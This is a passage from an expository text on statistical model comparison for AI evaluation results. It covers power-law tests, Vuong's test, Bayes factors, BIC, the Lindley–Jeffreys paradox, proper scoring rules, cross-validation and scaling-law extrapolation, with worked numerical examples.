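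Next the analyst generates a thousand or more artificial datasets from the fitted power law, fits a new power law to each and measures the same gap. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets with a larger gap than the real dataset. Here a high p-value counts in favor of the power law, and Clauset and colleagues rule the power law out at 0.1 or below. Each artificial dataset needs its own fit because the real gap is also measured from a curve fitted to the real data.

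The analyst compares the power law with the exponential, the log-normal, the stretched exponential and a power law whose tail cuts off only after that. They use Vuong's test for the non-nested pairs and a chi-squared test for the cut-off version, which contains the pure power law as a special case. If the p-value is 0.1 or more, they treat the comparison as undecided. In simulations with power-law and log-normal data, this rule cut wrong classifications to a few per thousand, even in fairly small samples. Using only the sign of the log-likelihood ratio produced many more.

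Somebody had suggested that each of the 24 datasets follows a power law. Seventeen passed the absolute test, and seven failed it, including earthquakes, forest fires and the wealth of the richest Americans. The published p-values for the comparison with the log-normal give the following counts.

| | Undecided | Log-normal favoured | Power law favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law passed the absolute test (17) | 16 | 1 | 0 |
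| Power law ruled out (7) | 2 | 4 | 1 |

No dataset both passed the test and favoured the power law over the log-normal. The log-normal was slightly ahead in 15 of the 16 undecided cases that passed, but it has an extra adjustable parameter, so a small lead means little. The power law had already failed the test on the only dataset that favoured it, the sizes of files downloaded from the web. A likelihood ratio alone would have selected the power law for that dataset. *J- and MJ-Type Tests for Non-Nested Parametric Survival Models* (2026) notes this weakness in Vuong's test, which cannot show that every candidate is wrong.

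Clauset and colleagues give their top rating, "good", to only one dataset, the number of times each word appears in *Moby Dick*. The power law describes the roughly 3,000 words that appear at least seven times, with a p-value of 0.49 on the absolute test, and it clearly beats the exponential and the stretched exponential. They write that none of the alternatives carries any weight, but that is harder to reconcile with their result for the log-normal. With a z of 0.395 and a p-value of 0.69, the data do not separate the power law from the log-normal, its closest rival, even in this best case.

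Clauset and colleagues warn that such a tie matters when someone extrapolates into the tail to predict rare, large events. An evaluator does this when estimating the chance of a rare, severe failure from a sample of milder ones.

Virkar and Clauset (2014), in *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data*, adapted the procedure to data available only as counts within ranges, and found that grouping data this way further reduces the procedure's power to tell distributions apart. Evaluators who publish success rates only for broad bands of task length similarly make it harder for others to test a rival curve.

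### The choice of rivals

Critics object that a likelihood ratio depends on which rivals the analyst names. The results are 241,000 times as probable under model A as under the constant rate and 1.15 times as probable as under B, but only 0.71 times as probable as under the best-fitting logistic curve. After seeing the results, an analyst can also invent a rival that gives probability 1 to the system solving exactly the 32 tasks it solved and failing the other 28. The results are about 4 trillion times as probable under that rival as under A.

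Likelihoodists accept all four numbers but distinguish support for one hypothesis over another from a reason to believe it. They say the invented rival was absurd from the start, so nobody should believe it. This answer is coherent, but it means that something other than the likelihood has to exclude absurd hypotheses. Clauset and colleagues concede that, under their own procedure, researchers can almost always find a family of curves that fits better if it has enough parameters, so they must use prior knowledge to decide which hypotheses are reasonable.

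The objection is stronger against a report that gives a single ratio than against the method itself. If a report lists every model's log-likelihood on the same data, readers can compare any two models by subtraction. No such list is complete, but if the individual results are public, a reader who thinks the author left out a strong rival can fit it and compare it with the others.

### Results that are not independent

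Multiplying probabilities across observations assumes that the observations are independent given the model. But evaluators run the same task several times, and the attempts tend to agree. If A were true, 60 independent results would favour it over B by a log-likelihood difference of 1.36 on average, a ratio of 3.9, with a z of about 0.9. Suppose the evaluator runs each task eight times, all eight attempts always end the same way, and the analysis treats them as 480 independent results. The log-likelihood difference becomes 10.9, the ratio more than 50,000 and z about 2.5, which passes the usual 5% threshold even though the repeats added no information.

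Real attempts don't agree perfectly, but they were unanimous in 83% of the system-task pairs that Nguyen and Fithian examined, so the inflation could be large. A simple correction for Vuong's test is to add up the differences from all attempts at one task and treat the total as a single observation. In the invented case, this gives 60 totals, each eight times as large as the difference from one attempt. The standard deviation is also eight times as large, so z returns to 0.9. If tasks within a family resemble each other, the family should be the unit instead, although a suite with few families then provides few totals for calculating a standard deviation.

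Observations in a time series need a different correction. *The Three-Dimensional Decomposition of Volatility Memory* (2025) uses Vuong's test to compare models of day-to-day price swings in financial markets. It suggests either a standard deviation that allows for correlation between neighbouring observations or a bootstrap that resamples whole stretches of the series. A trend in time horizons may need something similar, because successive systems from one developer share much of their design. But the trend includes only a dozen systems, which leaves very few stretches to resample.

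These corrections fix z but not the inflated likelihood ratio. To fix the ratio, the analyst has to include the dependence in both models, for example by giving each task its own difficulty in addition to its length. METR's weighting is a partial substitute, since it counts a family of nine similar tasks as three. But a weighted log-likelihood is not the logarithm of a probability that any model assigns to the data, so Royall's thresholds of 8 and 32 and Wilks's chi-squared table do not apply to it without adjustment. An evaluator who wants a p-value from weighted fits has to simulate one.

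## Bayes factors and the cost of flexibility

Comparing models by their maximised likelihoods favours those with more parameters. Bayesian statisticians instead average the likelihood over the parameter values, weighted by a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value was before the results came in.

### Prior odds and posterior odds

Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist, developed this approach in a 1935 paper and in his book *Theory of Probability*. He wanted to measure how strongly data support one scientific law over another, including when they favor the simpler law. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) is the standard guide to using the approach.

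Bayes's theorem gives the probability of a model M₁ after seeing data D as P(D | M₁) × P(M₁) / P(D). Dividing by the same expression for a rival M₂ removes P(D):

P(M₁ | D) / P(M₂ | D) = [P(D | M₁) / P(D | M₂)] × [P(M₁) / P(M₂)].

The Bayes factor is the ratio in the first bracket on the right, and multiplying it by the prior odds gives the posterior odds. If the Bayes factor is 3, an evaluator who thought the two models equally probable should now give M₁ a probability of 75%. A colleague who started at 6 to 1 against M₁ should move to 2 to 1 against it, or 33%. The two evaluators can disagree about the models and still agree on the Bayes factor, which *The Bayesian Way* (2025) describes as the change in the prior odds.

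When neither model has free parameters, the Bayes factor is just the likelihood ratio, so it is 1.15 for models A and B of the 60 tasks. When a model has parameters θ with a prior π(θ), the probability it gives to the data is

P(D | M) = ∫ P(D | θ, M) π(θ | M) dθ.

This is the marginal likelihood, the likelihood averaged over the prior.

### Fourteen passes in twenty tasks

Suppose an AI system passes 14 of 20 tasks, each a choice between two answers. One model fixes the pass rate at 0.5, the rate for pure guessing. The rival model treats the rate as unknown.

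At a pass rate r, the probability of 14 passes out of 20 is 38,760 × r¹⁴ × (1 − r)⁶, where 38,760 is the number of ways to choose which 14 tasks the system passes. This probability is 0.037 at a rate of 0.5 and 0.192 at the best-fitting rate, 0.7, so the result is 5.2 times as probable at 0.7 as at 0.5. But nobody proposed 0.7 before seeing the results. If the evaluator starts with a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the average probability of 14 passes is 1/21, or 0.048. The Bayes factor in favour of the unknown rate over 0.5 is then 0.048/0.037, or only 1.3.

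| Passes out of 20 | Probability if the rate is 0.5 | Probability if the rate is unknown | Best-fit ratio | Bayes factor for the unknown rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.176 | 0.048 | 1.0 | 0.27 |
| 12 | 0.120 | 0.048 | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| 14 | 0.037 | 0.048 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 0.0046 | 0.048 | 47 | 10 |
| 18 | 0.00018 | 0.048 | 1,574 | 263 |

There are 21 possible outcomes, from 0 to 20 passes, and each model divides a total probability of 1 among them. The unknown rate with a uniform prior gives every outcome the same 1/21. The fixed rate puts 88% of its probability on the seven outcomes from 7 to 13, so the Bayes factor favours it if one of those occurs and favours the unknown rate otherwise. This penalises flexibility without a separate correction, because the probability a model puts on outcomes that did not happen leaves less for the one that did. The Bayes factor can therefore support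 the simpler model, which the best-fit ratio cannot do because it never falls below 1. For example, ten passes favour a rate of 0.5 by 3.7 to 1.

The drop from 5.2 to 1.3 happens because the average likelihood under the uniform prior is only a quarter of its peak. *Accelerating Discovery* (2026), a work on particle physics, calls this kind of reduction an Occam's razor term and notes that a more complex model is favored only if its likelihood ratio outweighs that term.

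If the evaluator had decided beforehand that the system could not do worse than guessing, and had used a uniform prior from 0.5 to 1, the Bayes factor would rise to 2.5. Rates below 0.5 had half the prior weight but supplied only about 4% of the earlier average, so moving that weight to rates above 0.5 nearly doubles the average. The model still has one free parameter, so the penalty for flexibility depends on how widely a model spreads its predictions, not directly on how many parameters it has.

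The two-sided p-value is 0.115, which is the probability, if the rate is 0.5, of a result at least as far from 10 passes as the one observed (14 or more, or 6 or fewer). It includes outcomes that did not occur and is calculated without a rival model. It is also not the probability that the system is guessing, which, with equal prior odds, is 44% under the uniform prior and 29% under the restricted one.

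### A score for predictions made in sequence

Kass and Raftery also interpret the marginal likelihood in a way that does not require either model to be true. Each model predicts the 20 results one at a time, and the product of the probabilities it gives them is its marginal likelihood for the full sequence. The order of the results does not affect this product. The flexible model updates its distribution for the pass rate after each result. With a uniform prior, its probability of a pass after s passes in n tasks is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If the first three results are pass, pass and fail, it gives them probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, whose product is 1/12. The fixed rate gives 1/8. The flexible model predicts badly at first because it has little data, so it gets the higher marginal likelihood only if its later predictions make up for the early ones.

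Averaging also handles a rival that an analyst invents after seeing the results of the 60 tasks. Such a rival gives the observed list of passes and failures probability 1, but before the evaluation there were 2⁶⁰ rivals of this kind, one for each possible list. A model that averages over them with equal prior weight gives the observed list a probability of 1 in 2⁶⁰, and the Bayes factor favors A over that model by about 275,000 to 1.

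### Scales for the strength of evidence

Jeffreys gave verbal labels to ranges of the Bayes factor. Kass and Raftery merged two of his categories and then proposed their own scale.

| Description | Jeffreys, as simplified | Kass and Raftery |
|---|---|---|
| Not worth more than a bare mention | 1 to 3.2 | 1 to 3 |
| Substantial (Jeffreys) or positive (Kass and Raftery) | 3.2 to 10 | 3 to 20 |
| Strong | 10 to 100 | 20 to 150 |
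| Decisive (Jeffreys) or very strong (Kass and Raftery) | over 100 | over 150 |

On both scales, the Bayes factors of 1.3 and 2.5 for 14 passes are not worth more than a bare mention. But the boundaries are conventions, and researchers set them differently. Kass and Raftery set the threshold for strong evidence at 20 rather than 10, and cite an argument that forensic evidence alone should reach posterior odds of 1,000 before a court treats it as conclusive. *Multi-wavelength analysis of the progenitor of GRB 230307A via Bayesian model comparison* (2025), a study of a gamma-ray burst, uses a "Jeffreys' scale" on which strong evidence begins at a Bayes factor of about 148. A Bayes factor of 50 would be strong evidence on the simplified version of Jeffreys's scale but moderate evidence on the one in that study. Reports should therefore give the Bayes factor as well as the verbal label.

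### BIC as an approximation

For most models the integral has no simple formula. With plenty of data, though, the likelihood has one narrow peak, and a normal curve approximates it well. The area under that curve gives

log P(D | M) ≈ log L̂ + log π(θ̂) + (d/2) log 2π − ½ log |H|,

where L̂ is the maximised likelihood, θ̂ the best-fitting parameters, d their number and H a matrix that measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak. Each new observation sharpens the peak, so H grows in proportion to the number of observations, n, and log |H| is d log n plus a constant. Discarding every term that does not grow with n leaves log L̂ − (d/2) log n. Multiplying by −2 gives the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

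BIC = −2 log L̂ + d log n.

A lower BIC is better, and half the difference between two models' BICs approximates the logarithm of their Bayes factor. For the 20 tasks, this gives a Bayes factor of 5.2/√20, or 1.16, fairly close to the exact value of 1.3.

The prior was among the terms discarded to get BIC, but BIC still implies one. Kass and Raftery explain that, when one model is nested in another, BIC closely approximates the Bayes factor for a normal prior centred on the simpler model's value and containing as much information as a single observation. For the pass rate, this means a normal prior on the log-odds, log(r/(1 − r)), with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, which puts 95% of its weight on rates between 2% and 98%. For an evaluator who thinks that range is much too wide, BIC will tend to favour the simpler model too strongly. With other priors, the error in BIC's approximation to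 the Bayes factor does not disappear even in very large samples.

Evaluators also have to decide what to count as n, the sample size in BIC. METR's standard model, for example, has 25 extra slopes. BIC favors separate slopes only if they raise the log-likelihood by more than 68 when n is the number of tasks (228), or by more than 109 when n is the number of system-task pairs (nearly 6,000). Kass and Raftery's rule is to count the observations that make the estimate more precise. Only a system's own results bear on its slope, so 228 is closer to the right count. Both thresholds are far above the gain of 19 needed to pass a chi-squared test at the 5% level. Kass and Raftery also warn that BIC can be very poor when models differ by many parameters, and cite a case with 115. Still, BIC is easy to compute from standard software, and Hamilton uses it to compare success curves for AI systems.

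### Several rivals at once

Bayes factors can compare models that are not nested, or trends that break at an unknown date, without special treatment. Raftery used them on the dates between 1974 and 1986 when ozone levels in Houston exceeded a high threshold, comparing a constant rate of such events with a gradual decline and an abrupt drop. The marginal likelihood of the abrupt-drop model averages over the possible dates of the drop, so the model must fit well enough at some dates to make up for the many at which it fits badly.

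The data favored the abrupt drop over the gradual decline by about 135 to 1, but over the constant rate by only 2.75 to 1. They favored the constant rate over the gradual decline by 50 to 1. If a report had compared only the two kinds of decline, the abrupt drop would have looked like a decisive winner, although the data barely supported any decline. Later work suggested that a change of measuring instruments could have caused the apparent drop.

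When no model is clearly best, an analyst can combine the models' conclusions, weighting each by its model's posterior probability. Kass and Raftery reanalysed data on 441 Irish students to estimate how much higher the odds of completing second-level education were at academic schools than at vocational ones, for able students from privileged homes. The odds were 23 times higher under a logistic curve and 91 times higher under a complementary log-log curve, which has the same number of parameters but is not symmetric. The Bayes factor in favour of the second curve was only 3.7.

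With equal prior odds, that factor gives the second curve a weight of 79%. The 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 10 to 52 under the logistic curve alone and from 13 to 314 after averaging over both curves, so the first interval left out most of the uncertainty. Averaging can include only the rivals that someone thought to fit. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi object more generally to using posterior probabilities to judge between models that are all false.

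### Sensitivity to the prior

The same 14 passes produce different Bayes factors under different priors for the unknown rate.

| Prior on the pass rate | Bayes factor for the unknown rate over exactly 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Uniform from 0.6 to 0.8 | 4.5 |
| Uniform from 0.5 to 1 | 2.5 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1.3 |
| U-shaped, with most weight near 0 and 1 | 0.91 |
| Uniform from 0.8 to 1 | 0.70 |

The U-shaped prior is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to one half, a common default for estimating a proportion. It reverses the direction of the evidence, but the Bayes factor of 0.91 is so close to 1 that the reversal hardly matters.

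Lovric (2025) proved in *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* that such reversals are unavoidable in the simplest normal model, where an analyst tests whether a mean is exactly zero. For any result significant at the 5% level, some priors make the Bayes factor favour a non-zero mean and wider ones make it favour zero. For example, suppose 50 observations give a z of 2.0. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.8 (in units of one observation's standard deviation) gives a Bayes factor of 1.2 to 1 against zero. Widening the prior's standard deviation to 1.5 gives a Bayes factor of 1.5 to 1 in favour of zero.

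Lovric regards the change of direction as worse than ordinary sensitivity. In his numbers, though, both results fall in the lowest category of either scale, which makes the change less alarming. At z = 2, no normal prior centred on zero can produce odds above 2.2 to 1 against zero. At z = 3 with 50 observations, the prior's standard deviation would have to exceed 12.7 to reverse the result, and few researchers would defend a prior that wide. The problem is more serious with a larger sample. At z = 1.96 with 5,000 observations, Lovric's priors give odds from 1.6 to 1 against zero to 21 to 1 in favour of it.

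As data accumulate, an estimate of the pass rate depends less and less on the prior, but the Bayes factor continues to depend on it, which people who have used Bayesian methods only for estimation may not expect. If the system passed 140 of 200 tasks, the Bayes factor would be about 1.1 million with a uniform prior from 0 to 1 and 2.3 million with one from 0.5 to 1. This factor of two does not matter when the evidence is that strong, but it can decide a close case.

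### The Lindley–Jeffreys paradox

In 1957 the statistician Dennis Lindley showed that a significance test and a Bayes factor can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. Jeffreys had already noticed the underlying cause, which *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) identifies as the way the Bayes factor changes with sample size when the p-value stays the same.

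The table below shows the effect for the two-choice tasks. In every row, the p-value against a rate of 0.5 is about 0.05. The Bayes factor uses a uniform prior on the rate from 0 to 1, and the last column assumes equal prior odds.

| Tasks | Passes | Bayes factor in favour of exactly 0.5 | Posterior probability of exactly 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 531 | 3.7 | 79% |
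| 10,000 | 5,098 | 12 | 92% |
| 100,000 | 50,310 | 37 | 97% |

With 100,000 tasks, a significance test at the 5% level would reject guessing or come very close, while the Bayesian would be 97% sure that the model was guessing. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, gives Lindley's own example, in which 16,818 observations produce a z of 1.96. The test rejects the hypothesis with 95% confidence, but a Bayesian ends up 95% sure that it is true.

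Both calculations are correct. The result in the last row is about 7 times as likely under a pass rate of 50.3% as under 50%. But the uniform prior puts almost all its weight on rates, such as 20% or 80%, that make 50,310 passes practically impossible, so the model with an unknown rate predicts the result badly on average.

Robert doubts that anyone should worry about a fixed z in ever larger samples. If the true rate differs from 0.5, z will grow without limit as tasks are added, and both methods will eventually reject guessing. He thinks the paradox is a warning about very diffuse priors. The same formula describes a fixed sample with an ever wider prior, and the Bayes factor then favours the null whatever the data are, because being completely undecided about the alternative leaves no basis for choosing it.

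Wijayatunga (2025), in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, attributes the conflict to testing a single exact value in place of a small range of acceptable ones. Kass and Raftery cite a rule that this shortcut is safe when the range is narrower than about half a standard error. With 20 two-choice tasks, "exactly 0.5" can represent a range from about 47% to 53%, but with 10,000 tasks it can represent only 49.9% to 50.1%. An evaluator who would not care whether a system scored 50% or 51% should state that range and test it, because the p-value and the Bayes factor for exactly 0.5 both test a narrower claim than the one that matters in practice.

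A more realistic alternative can also remove the conflict. Suppose the evaluator of 10,000 tasks had expected the pass rate to differ from guessing by at most two percentage points, and had used a uniform prior from 0.48 to 0.52. Then 5,098 passes would favour the unknown rate over guessing by 2.1 to 1. With the wide prior, the same result favoured guessing by 12 to 1.

### Informed priors, ranges and defaults

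One way supporters of Bayes factors respond to the sensitivity problem is to base the prior on evidence. Kass and Raftery describe biologists who expected two groups of bacteria of one strain to have equal mutation rates. A chi-squared test did not reject equality, but it could not show how strongly the data supported it. With a prior built from data on 12 other strains, which showed how large such differences usually are, the Bayes factor favoured equality by about 15 to 1. An evaluator could use the scores of earlier AI systems in the same way. But closely related data are rare, as Kass and Raftery concede, and a new system may differ from its predecessors, in which case the prior can mislead. In the table of priors, for example, someone whose experience suggested a rate of 80% to 100% would find that 14 passes favour guessing over the unknown rate.

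An evaluator can instead report how the Bayes factor varies with the priors. In a study of errors in database queries, Kass and his colleagues compared an explanation based on the number of conditions in a query with one based on its complexity. They shifted and stretched the priors' 15 adjustable settings to produce about ten million alternatives, and discarded some as unreasonable. The Bayes factor for complexity was about 8 under the original priors and at least 3 under all the remaining alternatives, so they claimed some evidence for complexity but not strong evidence.

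A range can also show which version of a rival the data exclude. Kass and Hsiao used 380 games to test whether the basketball player Vinnie Johnson had good and bad days beyond what luck would produce. The Bayes factor favored a constant underlying shooting rate by about 6 to 1 over a rate that varied from game to game with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, and by about 59 to 1 when the standard deviation was 4.9 points. The data were hard to reconcile with large variation but did not rule out small variation.

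It is hard to choose which priors a range should include. If every prior is allowed, the Bayes factor for 14 passes can be anything from almost 0 to 5.2, and the upper end is just the best-fit ratio. If the range includes only priors that the author finds reasonable, a critic can dispute the selection. Computing the range may also be slow. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) notes that sensitivity analysis is fast for simple models but can require a prohibitive amount of computation for complex ones.

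Default priors, fixed in advance for a whole class of problems, prevent an author from choosing a prior to suit the conclusion. BIC implies one such default, and software for comparing averages often uses another, a Cauchy distribution with a scale of about 0.707. In Lovric's example with 50 observations, that default gives a Bayes factor of 1.00, while a scale of 0.6 slightly favours a non-zero mean and a scale of 1 slightly favours zero. A default makes analyses comparable, but its scale may not suit the problem. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) constructs a prior for which the Bayes factor at a fixed z does not depend on sample size, as long as the likelihood peaks well inside the prior's range. The Bayes factor still depends on the width of that range.

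A flat prior over an unlimited range doesn't solve the problem either. Its total weight is infinite, so it can't be normalized, and the Bayes factor contains an arbitrary constant. This can happen with a time horizon if the evaluator sets no upper or lower limit on its logarithm. Some statisticians use part of the data to turn the flat prior into a usable one and calculate the Bayes factor from the rest. In a small evaluation, this leaves few results for the comparison, and the Bayes factor may depend on which results they use for the prior.

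### Computing the marginal likelihood

For a pass rate with a uniform or beta prior, the integral has an exact formula. For a logistic curve with two parameters, a computer can evaluate the likelihood on a fine grid and add up the results. Grids become impractical as the number of parameters grows, and METR's standard model has 52.

The normal approximation behind BIC works better if the analyst keeps the terms that BIC discards. Kass and Raftery's rough advice is to worry when there are fewer than five observations per parameter and to feel fairly safe above twenty, provided the likelihood has a regular shape. In the database study, this approximation gave a Bayes factor of 8.0 and a slower, more accurate calculation gave 10.8, but the error did not affect the conclusion.

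Simulation is more flexible but can fail without any obvious sign. The simplest method draws parameter values from the prior and averages their likelihoods. If the data confine each of six independent parameters to a tenth of its prior range, only about one draw in a million falls where the likelihood is high, so the few draws that land there determine the estimate.

Another method takes the harmonic mean of the likelihoods at draws from the posterior distribution, which most Bayesian software already produces. In theory this converges to the right value, but with 14 passes and a uniform prior, a tenth of the sum it needs comes from pass rates below 10%. The posterior gives those rates a probability of about three in 100 billion, so an ordinary run never reaches them and tends to overstate the marginal likelihood. Kass and Raftery called the method unstable but thought it often accurate enough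 for their broad categories of evidence. When a Bayes factor is as close to 1 as this one, an evaluator should check it with a second method.

Some models are too complicated for their likelihood to be calculated, but a computer can still simulate data from them. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) uses simulations to estimate marginal likelihoods for such models. These estimates depend on the prior as much as an exact integral does, so improving the algorithm cannot resolve a dispute about which pass rates were plausible before the evaluation.

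## Comparison by prediction of held-out data

A Bayes factor scores all of a model's predictions, including early ones that depend mostly on the prior. The dominant approach in machine learning instead fits each model first, then ranks the models only by how well they predict held-out data.

This kind of score depends much less on the prior than the Bayes factor does. In the example of 14 passes in 20 two-choice tasks, narrowing the prior on the pass rate from 0–1 to 0.5–1 nearly doubled the Bayes factor for an unknown rate over pure guessing. If each model instead predicts every result from the other 19, the unknown rate scores higher than guessing by a factor of 1.95 with the wide prior and 2.3 with the narrow one.

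### The log score and the Brier score

A single failure does not prove that a 90% forecast of success was wrong, so evaluators need a rule for scoring forecasts against outcomes. The log score is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the observed outcome. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of success and y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Lower is better for both. (*Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) defines the Brier score as a sum over both outcomes, which doubles it without changing any ranking.) The sum of the log scores is the negative log-likelihood, so the difference between two models' sums on held-out data is their log-likelihood ratio on that data.

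Both rules are strictly proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that a rule is proper if a forecaster who knows the true probability can't expect a better score by stating a different one, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. Counting how often the outcome that the forecast rated more probable occurred is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same credit for a pass.

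Suppose an AI system passes 19 of 20 easy held-out tasks, and three models each gave all 20 tasks the same probability of success.

| Forecast probability of success | Mean log score | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.346 | 0.0499 |
| 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.0475 |
| 0.85 | 0.249 | 0.0575 |

Both scores rank 0.95 first, but the log score ranks 0.85 second, while the Brier score ranks 0.999 second. Nearly all of the log score for 0.999 comes from the one failure, to which that model assigned a probability of 0.001. The Brier score for a single result cannot exceed 1, so it penalizes the overconfident model much less for the same failure. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) points out that strictly proper rules may rank forecasts differently whenever none is perfect, and recommends that evaluations always include the log score.

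The choice between the Brier score and the log score matters most for rare events. Suppose the true chance of a dangerous failure is 1 in 100, and one model gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000 while another gives it 2 in 100. Both are wrong by about one percentage point, so their expected Brier scores are almost equal. Under the log score, the first model's error adds about 12 times as much expected loss as the second's. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests that the Brier score may suit problems where overconfidence is less dangerous, which is rarely true of safety evaluations. However, a model that gives probability 0 to something that happens gets an infinitely bad log score, so a single mislabelled result can decide a comparison.

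### Cross-validation, ELPD and AIC

Setting aside part of a small dataset for testing leaves less for fitting, so cross-validation uses every observation for both. In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into k parts, fits the model to all but one, scores its predictions for the held-out part, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. Leave-one-out cross-validation treats each observation as its own part, so a dataset of 60 results requires 60 fits. Ten-fold cross-validation requires only ten, but each fit uses 54 results instead of 59, and the total score depends slightly on how the analyst divides the data.

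The table shows the results of leave-one-out cross-validation on the 60 tasks from the earlier sections, again assuming that they take 20, 63 and 200 minutes. Higher (less negative) values are better.

| Model | Fitted parameters | Log-likelihood, data used for fitting | Minus 1 per parameter | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant success rate | 1 | −41.46 | −42.46 | −42.48 |
| Constant risk per minute | 1 | −29.09 | −30.09 | −30.08 |
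| Logistic curve | 2 | −28.72 | −30.72 | −30.96 |
| Separate rate for each length group | 3 | −28.72 | −31.72 | −32.41 |

The logistic curve and the separate rates fit the data equally well to two decimal places. The separate rates do worse on held-out tasks because each is based on only 19 or 20 results and is more affected by noise. The constant-risk curve has a lower log-likelihood than the logistic curve on the data used for fitting, but a better score on held-out data.

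The last column estimates the expected log predictive density, or ELPD. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) defines it for a new dataset of the same size as the old one, drawn from the true process. The ELPD is the log probability the fitted model would give each new observation on average, summed over the observations. The paper averages each prediction over the posterior distribution of the parameters, whereas the table uses only the best-fitting values.

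When two models are compared on 60 tasks, the standard error of the difference in ELPD is √60 times the standard deviation of the per-task differences in their scores. Vuong's test uses the same calculation, except that here the scores come from held-out data. The logistic curve's ELPD is 11.5 higher than the constant rate's, with a standard error of 4.9. The constant-risk curve's ELPD is 0.9 higher than the logistic curve's, with a standard error of about 1.25, so these tasks don't show which of the two would predict better. Analysts also use ELPD to compare trends over time, as in the online reanalysis that disputes METR's constant doubling time.

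The Akaike information criterion, AIC, estimates almost the same quantity without any refitting:

AIC = −2 log L̂ + 2d,

which is the formula for BIC with 2 in place of log n. Dividing by −2 gives the log-likelihood minus 1 per parameter, the fourth column of the table. Half of that penalty removes the 0.5 that a useless parameter adds on average by fitting noise. The other half is there because the fitted value, having followed the noise in one sample, predicts the next sample worse than the true value would. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) describes AIC's target as the log predictive density of new data given a point estimate of the parameters.

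In the table, AIC comes within 0.02 of leave-one-out for the one-parameter models but is 0.7 too optimistic for the model with separate rates. AIC assumes a large sample, a roughly correct model and independent observations. It also keeps a useless extra parameter about 16% of the time however large the sample gets, while the rate at which BIC does so shrinks towards zero. This may not matter for prediction, because with plenty of data a useless parameter will have a fitted value close to zero. But someone who wants to know whether the parameter is needed has a reason to prefer BIC or a Bayes factor.

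### Choosing what to hold out

A model can score well in cross-validation by memorising if the held-out results resemble those used to fit it. In the earlier example, each of the 60 tasks had eight attempts, and all eight attempts at any given task had the same outcome. One rival to the logistic curve ignores task length and gives each task its own success rate, with a uniform prior.

If the evaluator holds out one attempt at a time, the rival uses the other seven attempts at the same task and assigns a probability of 8/9 to the eighth attempt's actual result. Its total log score over 480 attempts, with the sign reversed so that higher is better, is −56.5, against about −232 for the logistic curve. If the evaluator holds out whole tasks and scores one attempt at each, the rival has no data on the held-out task, so it predicts 50% every time and scores −41.6, while the logistic curve scores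 −31.0. An evaluator who wants to know about new tasks needs the second procedure, because the first shows which model would better predict a ninth attempt at a task already in the data.

Tasks within a family can leak information in the same way, so METR held out whole families when it compared success curves. Holding out families usually makes every model look worse. Nguyen and Fithian have also cross-validated rival curves.

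The right unit to hold out depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. For a claim about AI systems from other developers, the unit is a developer. For a claim about next year's systems, the evaluator should hold out the most recent releases, not a random selection from all years. There can be far fewer units than data points. *RoboJEPA* (2026), which fits scaling formulas to AI systems that predict what a robot will observe next, holds out 33 saved copies of large systems, but they come in only two sizes.

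### Prediction inside and outside the observed range

Leave-one-out cross-validation mostly tests interpolation. When an evaluator removes one 63-minute task from the 60 tasks, 19 others of that length remain, along with shorter and longer ones. To support a claim about longer tasks, the evaluator needs a different test, such as fitting the models to the short and medium tasks and predicting results on the long ones.

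Fitted that way, the logistic curve predicts 14% success on long tasks and the constant-risk curve predicts 19%. The system solved three of the 20 long tasks, or 15%, a result 1.13 times as probable under the logistic curve as under the constant-risk curve. Leave-one-out cross-validation had favoured the constant-risk curve by a factor of 2.4. The two tests therefore rank the curves in opposite orders, but neither difference is strong evidence.

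The best-studied extrapolations in AI use scaling laws, formulas that relate an AI system's performance to its size, its training data or its compute (the amount of calculation used to train it). Developers fit these formulas to small, cheap systems to decide how to build large, expensive ones. They usually measure performance by the loss, which for a language system is its mean log score for predicting the next token (a fragment of text).

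Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted power laws such as L = (N_c/N)^α, where L is the loss, N the size of the system, and N_c and α are constants. Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 systems, and one of their methods fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

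where D is the number of training tokens and E is a floor that no amount of size or data can lower.

The two groups gave different advice on system size. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) reports that the best size grows as compute to the power 0.73 in Kaplan and colleagues' results and 0.50 in the later ones. Compute is roughly proportional to size times data, so a developer with 100 times as much compute would make the system 29 times as large and use 3.5 times as much data under the first advice, but would increase both tenfold under the second.

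Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, which was more than four times the size of the largest system in their experiments. Chinchilla used the same compute as an earlier system, Gopher, but was a quarter of the size and was trained on four times as much data. It did better than Gopher on a large range of tasks.

According to *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), later researchers traced most of the disagreement to how each group had trained its systems and counted their size, so the shape of the curve was probably not the main cause. This limits what held-out data can show. If Kaplan and colleagues had held out some larger systems trained in the same way as the rest, their power law could well have predicted those systems accurately and still led to poor advice.

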